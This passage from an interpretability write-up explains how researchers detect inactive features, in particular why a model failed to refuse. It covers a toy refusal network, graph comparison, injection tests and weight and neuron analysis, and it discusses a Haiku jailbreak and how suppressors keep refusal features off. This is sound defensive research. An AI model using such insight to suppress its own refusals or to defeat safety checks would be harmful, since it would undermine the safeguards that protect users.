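2. Inject the feature at several strengths from zero to that limit, with attention free, and read the answers. The toy network starts to refuse at 3.33, within the range. If a refusal appears only at ten times the limit, the feature can produce one, but its absence has not explained the answer. Higher strengths are still worth plotting, to show where the text breaks down.
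3. Repeat the test with random directions of the same length and with other inactive features, at the same layer and position. Ten controls are few. If none of them produces a refusal, the true rate among such directions could still be as high as 26% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). With 50 controls, the limit is about 6%.
4. Check the route. Features that normally accompany a refusal should become active, and the effect should survive when later neurons stay within the ranges they have in ordinary refusals.
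5. Run the reverse test. Leave the feature alone and set its suspected suppressor to the value it has on a refused prompt. The feature should then activate without help, and the refusal should disappear again if the experimenter holds the feature at zero.

The last step tests the explanation most directly, because it changes the supposed cause and lets the model do the rest. Its result can be read together with that of the injection:

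| Injection within the natural range | Removing the suppressor | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Feature activates, refusal | Suppression of this feature explains the answer |
| Refusal | Feature stays inactive | A second suppressor, or a missing input |
| No refusal | Feature activates, refusal | The suppressor also acts through other features |
| No refusal | Feature activates, no refusal | The feature's absence did not decide the answer |

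In the second case, the researcher can remove the suppressor and trace the feature's preactivation again. If a large negative contribution remains, it points to another suppressor. If there are hardly any contributions of either sign, as on prompt B, the feature lacked an input, and the next experiment is to supply one.

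## Comparing attribution graphs across prompts

One way to find candidate features to test by injection is to build a complete attribution graph for each of two prompts, align the graphs, and look for nodes and paths that appear in only one of them. A comparison of this kind suggested which features were missing in the Haiku jailbreak.

### What a graph adds to a list of active features

Subtracting one prompt's activations from another's shows which features changed, while subtracting the graphs shows which features contributed differently to the output. The table shows both differences for the toy network, including F, which S inhibits but which has no connection to the output. Influence is the share of the refusal logit's input that flows through a node.

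| Node | Activation, refusing prompt | Activation, answering prompt | Influence, refusing prompt | Influence, answering prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 5 | 5 | 100% | 0 |
| S | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| R | 5 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| F | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Subtracting activations flags S, R and F, while subtracting influence flags D and R. Leaving out F is an improvement because F has no effect on the answer. D is flagged, even though its activation did not change, because the path from D through R to the refusal exists in only one graph.

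S also drops out of the graph, so comparing graphs can reveal the inactive feature R but not that S suppressed it. To find S, the analyst still has to trace R's preactivation on the answering prompt.

The paths also help to find where the failure starts. When R is inactive, every feature that depends on it is inactive too, so the comparison may show a long chain of missing nodes. The best candidate is usually the earliest missing node whose exciting sources are still active, as the features for making the dangerous object are in the jailbreak.

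### Matching, normalising and subtracting

A node is a feature at a token position, so an analyst comparing two graphs has to match both features and positions. Features match only if the two graphs use the same dictionary. Positions are easy to match when the prompts have the same number of tokens, but an invented surname may split into more tokens than a famous one. In that case, the analyst can align positions by role, such as the last token of the name, or ignore position and add up each feature's influence over the whole prompt.

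The graphs also need a common target, which tracing both from the same logit provides. A standard graph weights its paths by the probabilities of several likely next tokens, so two graphs may describe different mixtures of outputs. To study why a model didn't refuse, a researcher could trace both graphs from the logit for the first word of a refusal, even if that word had only a 2% probability on the prompt the model answered.

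Shares of influence can hide a large change in the size of a contribution. If S were 2.495 on the answering prompt, R's activation would be 0.01. R would still supply all of the refusal logit's input, so its influence would be 100% in both graphs, even though its contribution would have fallen from 6 to 0.012. The analyst should therefore compare the original arrows as well as the normalised ones.

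The analyst can group related nodes into supernodes, such as all the features for Texas, before or after subtracting. Grouping first is often safer, because a switch from one Texas feature to another then doesn't count as a difference.

### Changing the model instead of the prompt

*Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, 2026) keeps the prompt fixed and edits the model with MEMIT, which slightly alters the weights of several MLP layers so that the model states one fact differently. In the main example, Gemma-2-2B places the Eiffel Tower in Paris before the edit and in Rome after it. Friedman and Song build a graph of each version with the same cross-layer transcoder. Because the words and their positions are identical, the prompt can't introduce accidental differences between the graphs.

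They trace the original graph (A) from the logit for Paris and the edited graph (B) from the logit for Rome. For a node $n$ with activation $a_n$ and influence $I_n$, they calculate

$$\delta_n = \frac{a_n^{B} - a_n^{A}}{\max(a_n^{A}, a_n^{B})}, \qquad \text{score}_n = |\delta_n|\,\big|I_n^{B} - I_n^{A}\big|.$$

A node's $\delta_n$ is 1 if the node appeared with the edit and −1 if it disappeared. For the toy network's two prompts, with the refusal logit as the target in both, $\delta_n$ is 1 for R and 0 for D, S and F.

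Across 500 edits, 94.4% of the nodes in the edited graph were new, and 27.2% of the nodes in the original graph had disappeared. The shared nodes make up about 73% of the original graph but only 6% of the edited one, which implies that the edited graph has roughly 13 times as many nodes. The transcoder learned its features from the unedited model, so it probably responds to the edited model's unfamiliar activity with many features that mean little.

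To filter out this background, Friedman and Song use neighbouring prompts, which ask about other subjects with the same original answer, such as another landmark in Paris. The edit should not affect these prompts, so changes in activation on them are side effects. They set a floor at the 99th percentile of these changes and keep only the nodes whose activation changed by more than that. This reduced the two figures to 14.0% and 3.2%. They use paraphrases of the edited question only to test whether the edit carries over to new wording.

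Only about 1% of the changes on neighbouring prompts exceed the floor, so both figures are well above the background. However, the neighbouring prompts do not mention the Eiffel Tower, and MEMIT makes its change at the last token of the edited subject. The floor therefore does not account for any disturbance at that token that occurs regardless of the edit's content. One feature that seems to reflect such a disturbance ranked second among those that appeared in the Rome graph. It was also among the top features in 11 of the 24 other edits, and the texts that activate it made no obvious sense. Friedman and Song recommend discounting features that recur across unrelated edits. Editing a different fact about the same subject might give a stricter floor.

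Many of the other features are easy to connect with the edit. Features for the Louvre and the French Revolution disappeared, and features for Roman antiquity and the papacy appeared. But the strongest examples for some of the top 15 features that disappeared concern Java, Philadelphia and Jerusalem, so some features on the list may represent places in general.

The researchers then tested the features in the unedited model. They set the features that had appeared to positive values to see whether the new answer's logit rose, and suppressed those that had disappeared to see whether the old answer's logit fell. The table shows the effect of changing the top 5% of nodes together, across 24 edits. The comparison sets have the same number of nodes, chosen only by their influence in the relevant graph.

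| Nodes chosen by | New answer's logit | Old answer's logit |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit-Diff, no floor | +9.98 | −42.4 |
| Influence alone, same number of nodes | +5.90 | −41.3 |
| Circuit-Diff, with floor | +8.16 | −24.8 |
| Influence alone, same number of nodes | +4.94 | −35.3 |

The absolute sizes are optimistic because each set used its best strength, up to eight times the feature's activation, so the comparison between sets is more informative. Subtracting the graphs helped with the new answer, whose features are inactive in the original model, but not with the old answer, where taking the most influential nodes from the original graph worked as well or better.

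This is encouraging for the search for inactive features, but the edits are an easier case than a suppressed refusal. The Rome features were presumably inactive because nothing in the prompt suggested Rome, and the edit supplied that input. Circuit-Diff can identify features that would contribute to a different answer, but it does not show why they were inactive. It also requires an edit that produces the alternative behaviour, and Friedman and Song tested only factual edits.

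### Labelling features by their behaviour on other prompts

Grouping features by hand is slow. *Circuit-Diff* includes an automatic grouping tool based on an earlier method, which *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) describes and tests. The method starts with the graph of one prompt, such as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". A language model writes four or five related prompts, called probes, and the software records how each feature in the graph responds to them.

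Fixed rules then assign each feature one of four roles: detecting a particular word, representing a broader concept, tracking a relationship, or promoting an upcoming word. The rules labelled one feature as promoting "capital" because on the probes it peaked on "is", "the" and "as", usually just before "capital". The Dallas prompt alone, where it peaked on "is", might have suggested a detector for that word. Features with the same role and name form a supernode. In the Dallas graph, the method put 458 of 1,182 features into eight supernodes.

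To test the labels, Birardi and Paulo tried to replace one answer with another. For example, on a prompt whose answer is Indianapolis, they suppressed the features labelled for Indiana and its capital and injected the corresponding Minnesota features, taken from another prompt's graph. They counted a swap as successful if the model then produced the first part of the new answer.

| Type of question | Labelled features | Random features | Most influential features |
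|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Authors of books | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founders of companies | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Painters | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The random sets had the same number of features in each layer, and the influential sets had about the same total influence. The researchers also searched for a good strength for all three. The results are therefore good evidence that the labels identify matching groups in different graphs, at least for state capitals and books. Features for Minnesota would not normally be active on a prompt about Indiana, so the successful swaps also show that a group missing from one graph can be found in another and used to change the answer.

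In three of the four domains, the random features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled ones did, but they rarely produced the intended new answer. Suppressing a model's original answer is easy, so a drop in that answer's logit is weak evidence that an analyst has found the right features. A study of missing refusals should likewise check that the model refuses, not just that it stops giving its original reply.

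The method can label only features already in the starting prompt's graph. If a probe activated a refusal feature that was inactive on the starting prompt, the method would leave it out. Recording every feature that the probes activate would be a natural extension. Birardi and Paulo also suggest adding near-miss probes, which would differ from the starting prompt in one potentially confusing respect. Their current probes are all positive variations on the prompt.

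### Does automation find absences?

Annotating a graph by hand can take one or two hours. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) replaces this with a series of calls to GPT-5 mini, which describes each feature from texts that activate it and then groups the descriptions. The cost ranged from about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph to 60 cents for a dense one. The groups scored about as well as human annotations, or better, on two automatic measures of interpretability.

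They then annotated graphs for 1,000 excerpts from Wikipedia. A second language model scored the graphs for interesting computation. The researchers used the scores to choose ten for human review and found two of them interesting. In one, Gemma-2-2B completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork" while features for rivers were active, although the text had not mentioned water. This suggests that the model was already planning to name a river.

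No step in this process checks for missing features. The grouping model receives only features "that activated during this prompt" and is instructed to leave isolated ones ungrouped. A suppressor like S has no path to the output, so it would look isolated even if it survived pruning. The instructions do separate groups that suppress a concept from groups that represent it, so inhibition among active features can remain visible.

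The scoring model looks for hidden intermediate steps, parallel computations, abstraction, unexpected mechanisms and any other notable structure. A graph without an expected refusal group might count as unexpected, but the scoring model has to justify each score by naming specific supernodes or features, and a missing group has none. The researchers also kept only excerpts for which Gemma's most likely next word was correct, which excludes many of the cases where something failed to happen.

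An automated check can find a missing group of features if someone specifies what to expect. Patel and colleagues wrote 100 questions like the one about Dallas and checked each graph for a group representing the intermediate state or country. They found it in 97 graphs, and none of the other three was a confirmed case of an inactive feature. When they examined those three by hand, they found that two contained suitable features the annotation had missed. The third had none after pruning, but pruning kept only the few dozen most influential nodes, so the features may still have been active.

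With enough annotated graphs, software could build the list of expectations by identifying groups that occur in nearly all refusals. It could then flag harmful requests whose graphs lack one of these groups. An analyst would still have to choose refusals as the comparison, and the Dallas results suggest that many of the flags would be false.

### Differences that come from the tools

Many false differences come from *feature splitting*, where a dictionary represents one concept with several narrower features. This is why Haiku's twelve "during" prompts had no active feature in common. Suppose a dictionary splits "say during" into ten features and each prompt activates three of them at random. On average, a second prompt would activate only 0.9 of the first prompt's three features. A comparison would show about two missing features and two new ones, even though the model was doing the same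 thing on both prompts.

Ameisen and colleagues describe a related problem, *feature absorption*, where a general feature does not activate in some cases because more specific features cover them. A dictionary might have a feature for American cities that does not respond to New York or Los Angeles, because those cities have their own features. Comparing a prompt about Chicago with one about New York would then suggest that the model had failed to recognise New York as an American city. The feature is indeed inactive on the New York prompt, but this reflects how the dictionary divides up concepts.

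Supernodes reduce both problems if the grouping is good, but the methods that build them have difficulty with features that never occur together. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups units by how strongly they depend on each input word and contribute to each likely output. It averages the similarity of two units over the prompts where both appear in the graph, and sets it to zero if there are no such prompts. Two versions of "say during" that are never active together would therefore have a direct similarity of zero, though the clustering might still join them through a third unit that resembles both.

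Pruning can also remove a node from just one graph. Suppose the cut-off is the usual 80% of influence, which Ameisen and colleagues call arbitrary, and a node ranks third in both graphs with 15% of the influence. The node is kept if the two nodes above it have 40% and 25%, because the three total 80%, but it is pruned if they have 50% and 20%, because the total is then 85%. An analyst can avoid mistaking a pruned node for an inactive one by subtracting the full graphs before pruning, or by looking up the activation of every missing node.

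Error nodes are harder to deal with. A path that runs through features in one graph may run through error nodes in the other, and so seem to vanish. In *Circuit-Diff*, the share of influence travelling from input to output entirely through features fell by a median of about 0.3 on the edited prompts, but hardly changed on neighbouring prompts. Training the transcoder further on the edited model recovered very little of the loss. If a jailbreak uses unusual text, its graph could have the same problem, and a missing refusal path might then be an active path that the dictionary can't represent.

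### How large a difference must be

Any two graphs will differ somewhere, so an analyst needs to know how much they typically differ when nothing relevant has changed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability findings in general need this kind of baseline. The title refers to a 2009 brain-imaging study in which researchers showed a dead salmon photographs of people. A standard analysis found apparent responses to the people's emotions because it tested many locations without correcting for chance.

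The paper produces a similar result with a language model with random weights. The model's averaged activity on 300 film reviews contained components that correlated, at the usual 5% significance level, with whether the review was positive. Attribution graphs offer even more chances for coincidence, since testing each of the roughly 2,350 active features on a ten-token Haiku prompt at the 5% level would produce about 118 false positives.

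Correcting for multiple tests solves that problem, but some spurious effects are larger than chance would produce and yet no larger than the effects in a random network. The paper therefore recommends a null distribution, which is the range of results the whole analysis produces when the proposed explanation is false. The choice of null depends on the claim. Randomising the weights tests whether an effect depends on what the model learned, while shuffling the labels tests whether it depends on the distinction between two groups of prompts.

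For a missing refusal, a simple null baseline is a set of prompt pairs that differ in wording but not in behaviour. If the graphs for two refusals of similar requests typically differ by 40 nodes, a 40-node difference between the graphs for a refusal and an answer is unremarkable.

Shuffling can then test a particular feature. Suppose R is active in the graphs of ten refused prompts and absent from the graphs of ten answered ones. The analyst shuffles the labels "refused" and "answered" 99 times, each time recording the best separation *any* feature achieves. If none matches R's, the p-value is 1/(99 + 1) = 0.01. Using the best feature from each shuffle accounts for the number of features searched. The test takes little compute because it reuses the same graphs, and as few as 20 shuffles can give a p-value below 0.05.

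A low p-value would not show that R's absence caused the answers. Features that represent an accidental difference between the two groups, or features downstream of R, could separate the groups just as well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls the broader problem non-identifiability, meaning that several incompatible explanations fit the same evidence. It recommends more targeted interventions when several causes could each produce the behaviour.

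The paper does not apply its requirements to exploratory work. An analyst who only wants candidate features to inject can compare two graphs without a null, but will probably waste some injections on accidental differences.

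## Whether weights or raw neurons avoid the problem

The remedies so far start from a prompt and add a second prompt, an ablation or an injection. Researchers can instead study the weights between features, which are the same on every prompt, or drop the feature dictionary and trace the model's own neurons, which are rarely exactly zero. The weights record suppression, but the usual way of cleaning them up removes it. Tracing neurons assigns some attribution to a suppressor, but the attribution shrinks as the suppression gets stronger.

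### Suppression in the weights

In the toy network, the weight from S to R is −2 whether or not either feature is active, so an analyst who lists R's inputs will find the suppressor without running a prompt. For features $i$ and $j$ of a cross-layer transcoder, the corresponding quantity is the virtual weight

$$V_{ij} = \Big\langle \sum_{\ell} W_{dec,i}^{\ell},\; W_{enc,j} \Big\rangle,$$

where the sum runs over the layers that $i$ writes to before $j$ reads. It leaves out routes through attention, whose strength varies with the prompt.

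Ameisen and colleagues had some success with such weights. For example, they could see that Haiku's features for harmful requests receive input from features for many specific kinds of harm. But most of the weights they looked at were hard to understand. Many of the strongest connections of a feature that promotes the names of games had no clear relation to games.

They blame interference, which arises because a model has more features than dimensions. Three features in a two-dimensional space can be at most 120° apart, so each has a dot product of −0.5 with the other two. The negative value comes only from the shortage of dimensions, though it looks like mild suppression. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) reproduced the effect in small networks that represent 100 features in 20 dimensions. In two networks trained from different random seeds, the useful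 weights were clearly positive in both, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In a harder version, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so discarding the small ones would not have separated them.

A dictionary with 30 million features has about 450 trillion pairs of features, and nearly all of them will have a non-zero weight, so an analyst needs a way to filter them.

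### The co-activation filter

The usual filter asks how often two features are active together. A weight between features that never occur together seems safe to ignore, because it never affects anything. Ameisen and colleagues give two versions, expected residual attribution (ERA) and a target-weighted form (TWERA):

$$V_{ij}^{\text{ERA}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(a_j > 0)\,a_i\big]\,V_{ij}, \qquad V_{ij}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i\,a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\,V_{ij}.$$

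Here $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the activations of the source and the target, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over a large body of text. The indicator $\mathbf{1}(a_j > 0)$ is 1 when the target is active and 0 otherwise. TWERA gives more weight to text where the target is strongly active, because weak activations are often hard to interpret.

Suppose the toy network answers half of its prompts (D = 5, S = 4, R = 0) and refuses the other half (D = 5, S = 0, R = 5).

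| Link | Virtual weight | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| D to R | +1 | +2.5 | +5 |
| S to R | −2 | 0 | 0 |

S determines every answer, but its link scores zero because R is never active when S is. Averaging over the whole dataset therefore leaves the same blind spot as a single attribution graph.

When S suppresses R imperfectly, the link from S gets a small nonzero score. If S = 1 and R = 3 on a tenth of the prompts, and the network refuses only 40% of them outright, the link scores −0.2 on ERA and −0.26 on TWERA. Both scores come entirely from the prompts on which S did not silence R.

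Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that such filters "will miss important inhibitory weights". They also measured how often the two features connected by a weight were active together, using 1,000 features and about 150 million tokens. Many of the largest positive weights connected features that were never active together, which suggests interference. They note that this reasoning is less secure for negative weights, because a strong negative weight could itself prevent the two features from activating together.

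However, large negative weights between features that never occur together can also be harmless. Olah and colleagues trained a network on two sets of features that never appeared in the same input, and found very large negative weights between the sets. These weights don't hurt the network's performance, because they only push down outputs that should be zero anyway. To distinguish such a weight from one that really suppresses its target, an analyst has to know whether anything was exciting the target at the time, as D excites R.

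Ameisen and colleagues also used a different filter, which would keep the link from S to R. To study addition, they kept only features that were active on at least 10 of 10,000 addition prompts, then read all the weights among them. Most of the connections made sense. Two features can pass this filter without being active on the same prompt, so S and R would both pass if the set contained both refused and answered requests. As with contrastive pairs, the analyst still has to think of refusals when choosing the prompts.

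### Scoring a link by the effect of removing it

A better filter would remove a link and measure what changes. Turner, Wu and Batson did this in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (August 2026) for a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They trained a transcoder with 4,096 features for the model's MLP and wrote out all of the roughly 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and logits.

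They scored the weights in two ways. *Helpfulness* is the average rise in the model's prediction error (its loss) when a weight is removed, so a harmful weight has a negative score. *Effectiveness* is an estimate of how far the output probabilities move, for better or worse:

$$\text{effectiveness}(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}_p(a)\big],$$

where $a$ lists the amount the weight adds to each logit and the variance is taken over the model's output probabilities $p$.

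For a weight $w$ into a feature, $a$ depends on how much the weight changes the feature's activation. If $s$ is the source's activation and $f_{pre}$ is the feature's preactivation, the change is

$$\Delta f = f - \text{JumpReLU}(f_{pre} - s\,w).$$

Turner and colleagues chose this formula partly because a linear estimate assigns zero effect to inhibition that turns a feature off. In the toy network, S contributes 4 × (−2) = −8 to R's preactivation of −3. Removing that contribution would raise the preactivation to 5, so $\Delta f$ = 0 − 5 = −5. The link therefore counts as lowering the refusal logit by 6 and passes the filter.

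The score is still too low. With refusing and answering as the only outputs, the link's effectiveness on this prompt is 0.32 nats, but removing the link would move the output by about 2.0. The estimate uses the probabilities from the original run, where the chance of refusal is only 2%, so a link that successfully suppresses refusal gets a lower score.

One of their examples shows interference in practice. The model correctly completes "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E", but the largest direct weight from the last token, "IN", points to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. That weight can only make predictions worse, and it is about a thousandth as effective as the best weights from the same token. Ranking the weights by effectiveness instead of size moved "E" up to second place.

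The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, and removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only 0.01 nats. But 47.6% of a random sample had positive average helpfulness, which implies the helpful weights far outnumber the original model's parameters. Cleaning up the weights therefore did not produce a circuit small enough to read.

Negative weights accounted for about 30% of total effectiveness, and they explained one feature, which responds to line breaks in repetitive code, better than positive weights did. The feature's largest positive weights come from token positions, but these add up to a nearly constant amount. Negative weights from other whitespace tokens, such as spaces, were among the most helpful. Attention to earlier code excites the feature on both line breaks and spaces, and the negative weights keep it mostly inactive on the spaces.

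This is good evidence that scoring by effect can reveal suppression, but it doesn't cleanly test the links that co-activation drops. The feature was sometimes weakly active on whitespace, so the old filter would have given those links some credit. Turner and colleagues also report that effectiveness closely tracks expected attribution. But for weights into features, they had already corrected expected attribution for inhibition in the same way, so the agreement doesn't show how many suppressors the original formula misses.

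The model has only one layer, so it has no weights from one feature to another, and the study contains no direct counterpart of S and R. The method also removes one weight at a time. If S and a second suppressor are each enough to keep R off, removing either link leaves R off, and both links score zero. The scores for attention weights assume that no feature turns on or off. Turner and colleagues add that the measurements do not scale well to the largest models.

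Averaging over ordinary text can also hide weights that matter for safety research. Suppose an odd phrase in a jailbreak suppresses a refusal feature through an interference weight. That weight may be useless or harmful on the training data, so a filter would rightly discard it as noise, even though it made the jailbreak succeed. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that interference weights help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. They think alignment research can probably ignore these weights, but they are not fully convinced.

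### Describing a feature that never activates

Weights can also suggest what an inactive feature would do if active. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) compare each feature's encoder with the model's token embeddings to find the words that activate it, and its decoder with the unembedding to find the words it promotes. They also calculate how the feature would alter the queries and keys of the next attention layer. None of this needs activation data, so an analyst could pick out possible refusal features without finding a prompt that activates them.

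The method works for only some features. In two Gemma 2 models, about a quarter of features promoted a coherent group of words. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share rose from almost none in the first layers to over half in the last. Liu and Deng paired such features with matched features and switched off each one. In 88% to 100% of pairs, switching off the feature that promoted a coherent group changed the logit of the predicted word more. They ran these tests on prompts where the features were already active, so the results confirm what a feature does when it is on. The method doesn't identify what would keep a feature off.

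### Neurons and their gates

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), traces circuits through a model's neurons, without a transcoder. On subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons reproduced the model's preference almost perfectly, so the circuit was about as small as one built from autoencoder features. The earlier work on sparse feature circuits had needed far more neurons. Arora and colleagues attribute the improvement to measuring neurons before the MLP's final matrix mixes them, and to a better rule for assigning credit.

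Neuron graphs have a clear advantage for studying suppression. They have no dictionary reconstruction errors, so a suppressor can't be hidden in an error node.

Neurons in current models are also more complicated than a ReLU. *Prox* (2026) gives the formula for the most widely used type, found in Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral models:

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \big(xW_{up} \odot \text{SiLU}(xW_{gate})\big)\,W_{down}.$$

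Each neuron has two inputs, called the gate and the up value. Its output is the up value multiplied by $\mathrm{SiLU}(g) = g/(1+e^{-g})$, where $g$ is the gate. SiLU is close to $g$ for large positive gates and slightly negative for gates below zero, and its minimum is about −0.278. The output is exactly zero only if the gate or the up value is zero. Gerstner and Schütze (2026) point out in *GLUScope* that either input can be positive or negative, which gives four sign combinations. The values below are invented.

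| Gate | Up value | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| +3 | +2 | +5.7 |
| +3 | −2 | −5.7 |
| −3 | +2 | −0.28 |
| −3 | −2 | +0.28 |

A neuron with a large negative activation therefore has an open gate and is writing its output vector in reverse, so it has not been suppressed. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a Llama neuron whose negative activations promote "John" in two unrelated contexts, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. In the circuit that Arora and colleagues found for the capital of the state containing Dallas, 13 of the 23 highlighted neurons carry a minus sign. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a Goodfire study, found that neurons in a Qwen model have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. A graph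 that dropped negative activations would miss much of what neurons do, but the suppressed neurons are the ones with activations near zero.

### How much credit a silenced neuron passes on

The toy network can show what happens near zero if R has a SiLU in place of its ReLU and no second input. Arora and colleagues assign credit with RelP, which multiplies a neuron's activation by a gradient calculated with attention, normalisation and SiLU's multiplying factor held fixed. With D = 5, RelP gives S the following credit for the refusal logit.

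| S | Preactivation of R | Output of R | Credit to S | True effect of S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | −0.2 | −0.09 | −2.8 | −6.1 |
| 4 | −3 | −0.14 | −0.46 | −6.1 |
| 6.5 | −8 | −0.003 | −0.005 | −6.0 |

With a ReLU, the credit in all three rows would be zero. With a smooth function, credit falls gradually instead of dropping suddenly. This helps with a neuron held just below zero, but a strongly suppressed neuron still passes on almost no credit.

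A cut-off can then remove what is left. For the Dallas question, Arora and colleagues kept neurons whose credit was at least 0.5% of the summed logits of the five most likely next words. As written, their rule accepts only positive credit, so it would exclude S in every row. A refusal that was not among those five would not contribute to the total.

With paired prompts, their method can give R its credit, just as paired prompts do for features.

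### What a cut-off for small activations discards

In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a router sends each token to a few groups of neurons called experts. Tigges and colleagues tested how much small activations matter by setting the weakest 92.2% of expert neurons to zero on every token. The loss rose by only 2.9%.

That result supports ignoring small activations when explaining what the model did. It provides little evidence about suppressed neurons, because changing R from −0.14 to 0 hardly affects the toy network either. To explain a missing refusal, we need to know how the output would change if R rose to 5, and no test that sets small values to zero can measure that.

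The 92.2% figure also excludes an expert that is always on. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons, according to the LessWrong post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026). The post applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. A circuit for one grammatical task may need only 200 neurons, but a search for unexpected suppressors would have to start from a much longer list.

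Small activations can also add up. In *Closed Gates Leak*, Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026) studied a pattern in which each layer of a model partly cancels what the previous layer wrote. They traced most of the effect to neurons with closed gates, whose slightly negative values write back a weak, reversed copy of their input. Setting those values to zero in a single MLP almost eliminated the cancellation. Earlier researchers had suggested that the cancellation was large-scale suppression, with the later layer removing irrelevant or incorrect features.

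But little of this cancellation depended on content. In the six models where it was clearest, 55% to 70% of it was damping that a random direction would also have received, and at most 12% was specific to what the previous layer had written at that token. A graph that included every closed neuron would therefore contain much inhibition unrelated to why a particular feature stayed inactive.

Some closed neurons carry specific information. Kong and colleagues found that removing negative preactivations from a few neurons damaged grammar. Those neurons separate similar inputs by giving them very different negative preactivations. A cut-off that treats all closed gates as noise would lose this distinction.

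The preactivation is a better guide to suppression than the output. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines a neuron that responds to verbs of speech such as "whispered". Its average preactivation is −2, and the words "is" and "are" push it down to about −7. The neuron uses GELU, which turns −2 into −0.05 and −7 into practically zero, so its output is closest to zero on the words that suppress it most.

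An analyst could trace any neuron's gate the same way they would trace an inactive feature's preactivation. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons at each token, far fewer than the 30 million features in the largest Haiku dictionary, so a systematic search would take less compute. The analyst would still have to work out which closed gates would have changed the answer if they had opened.
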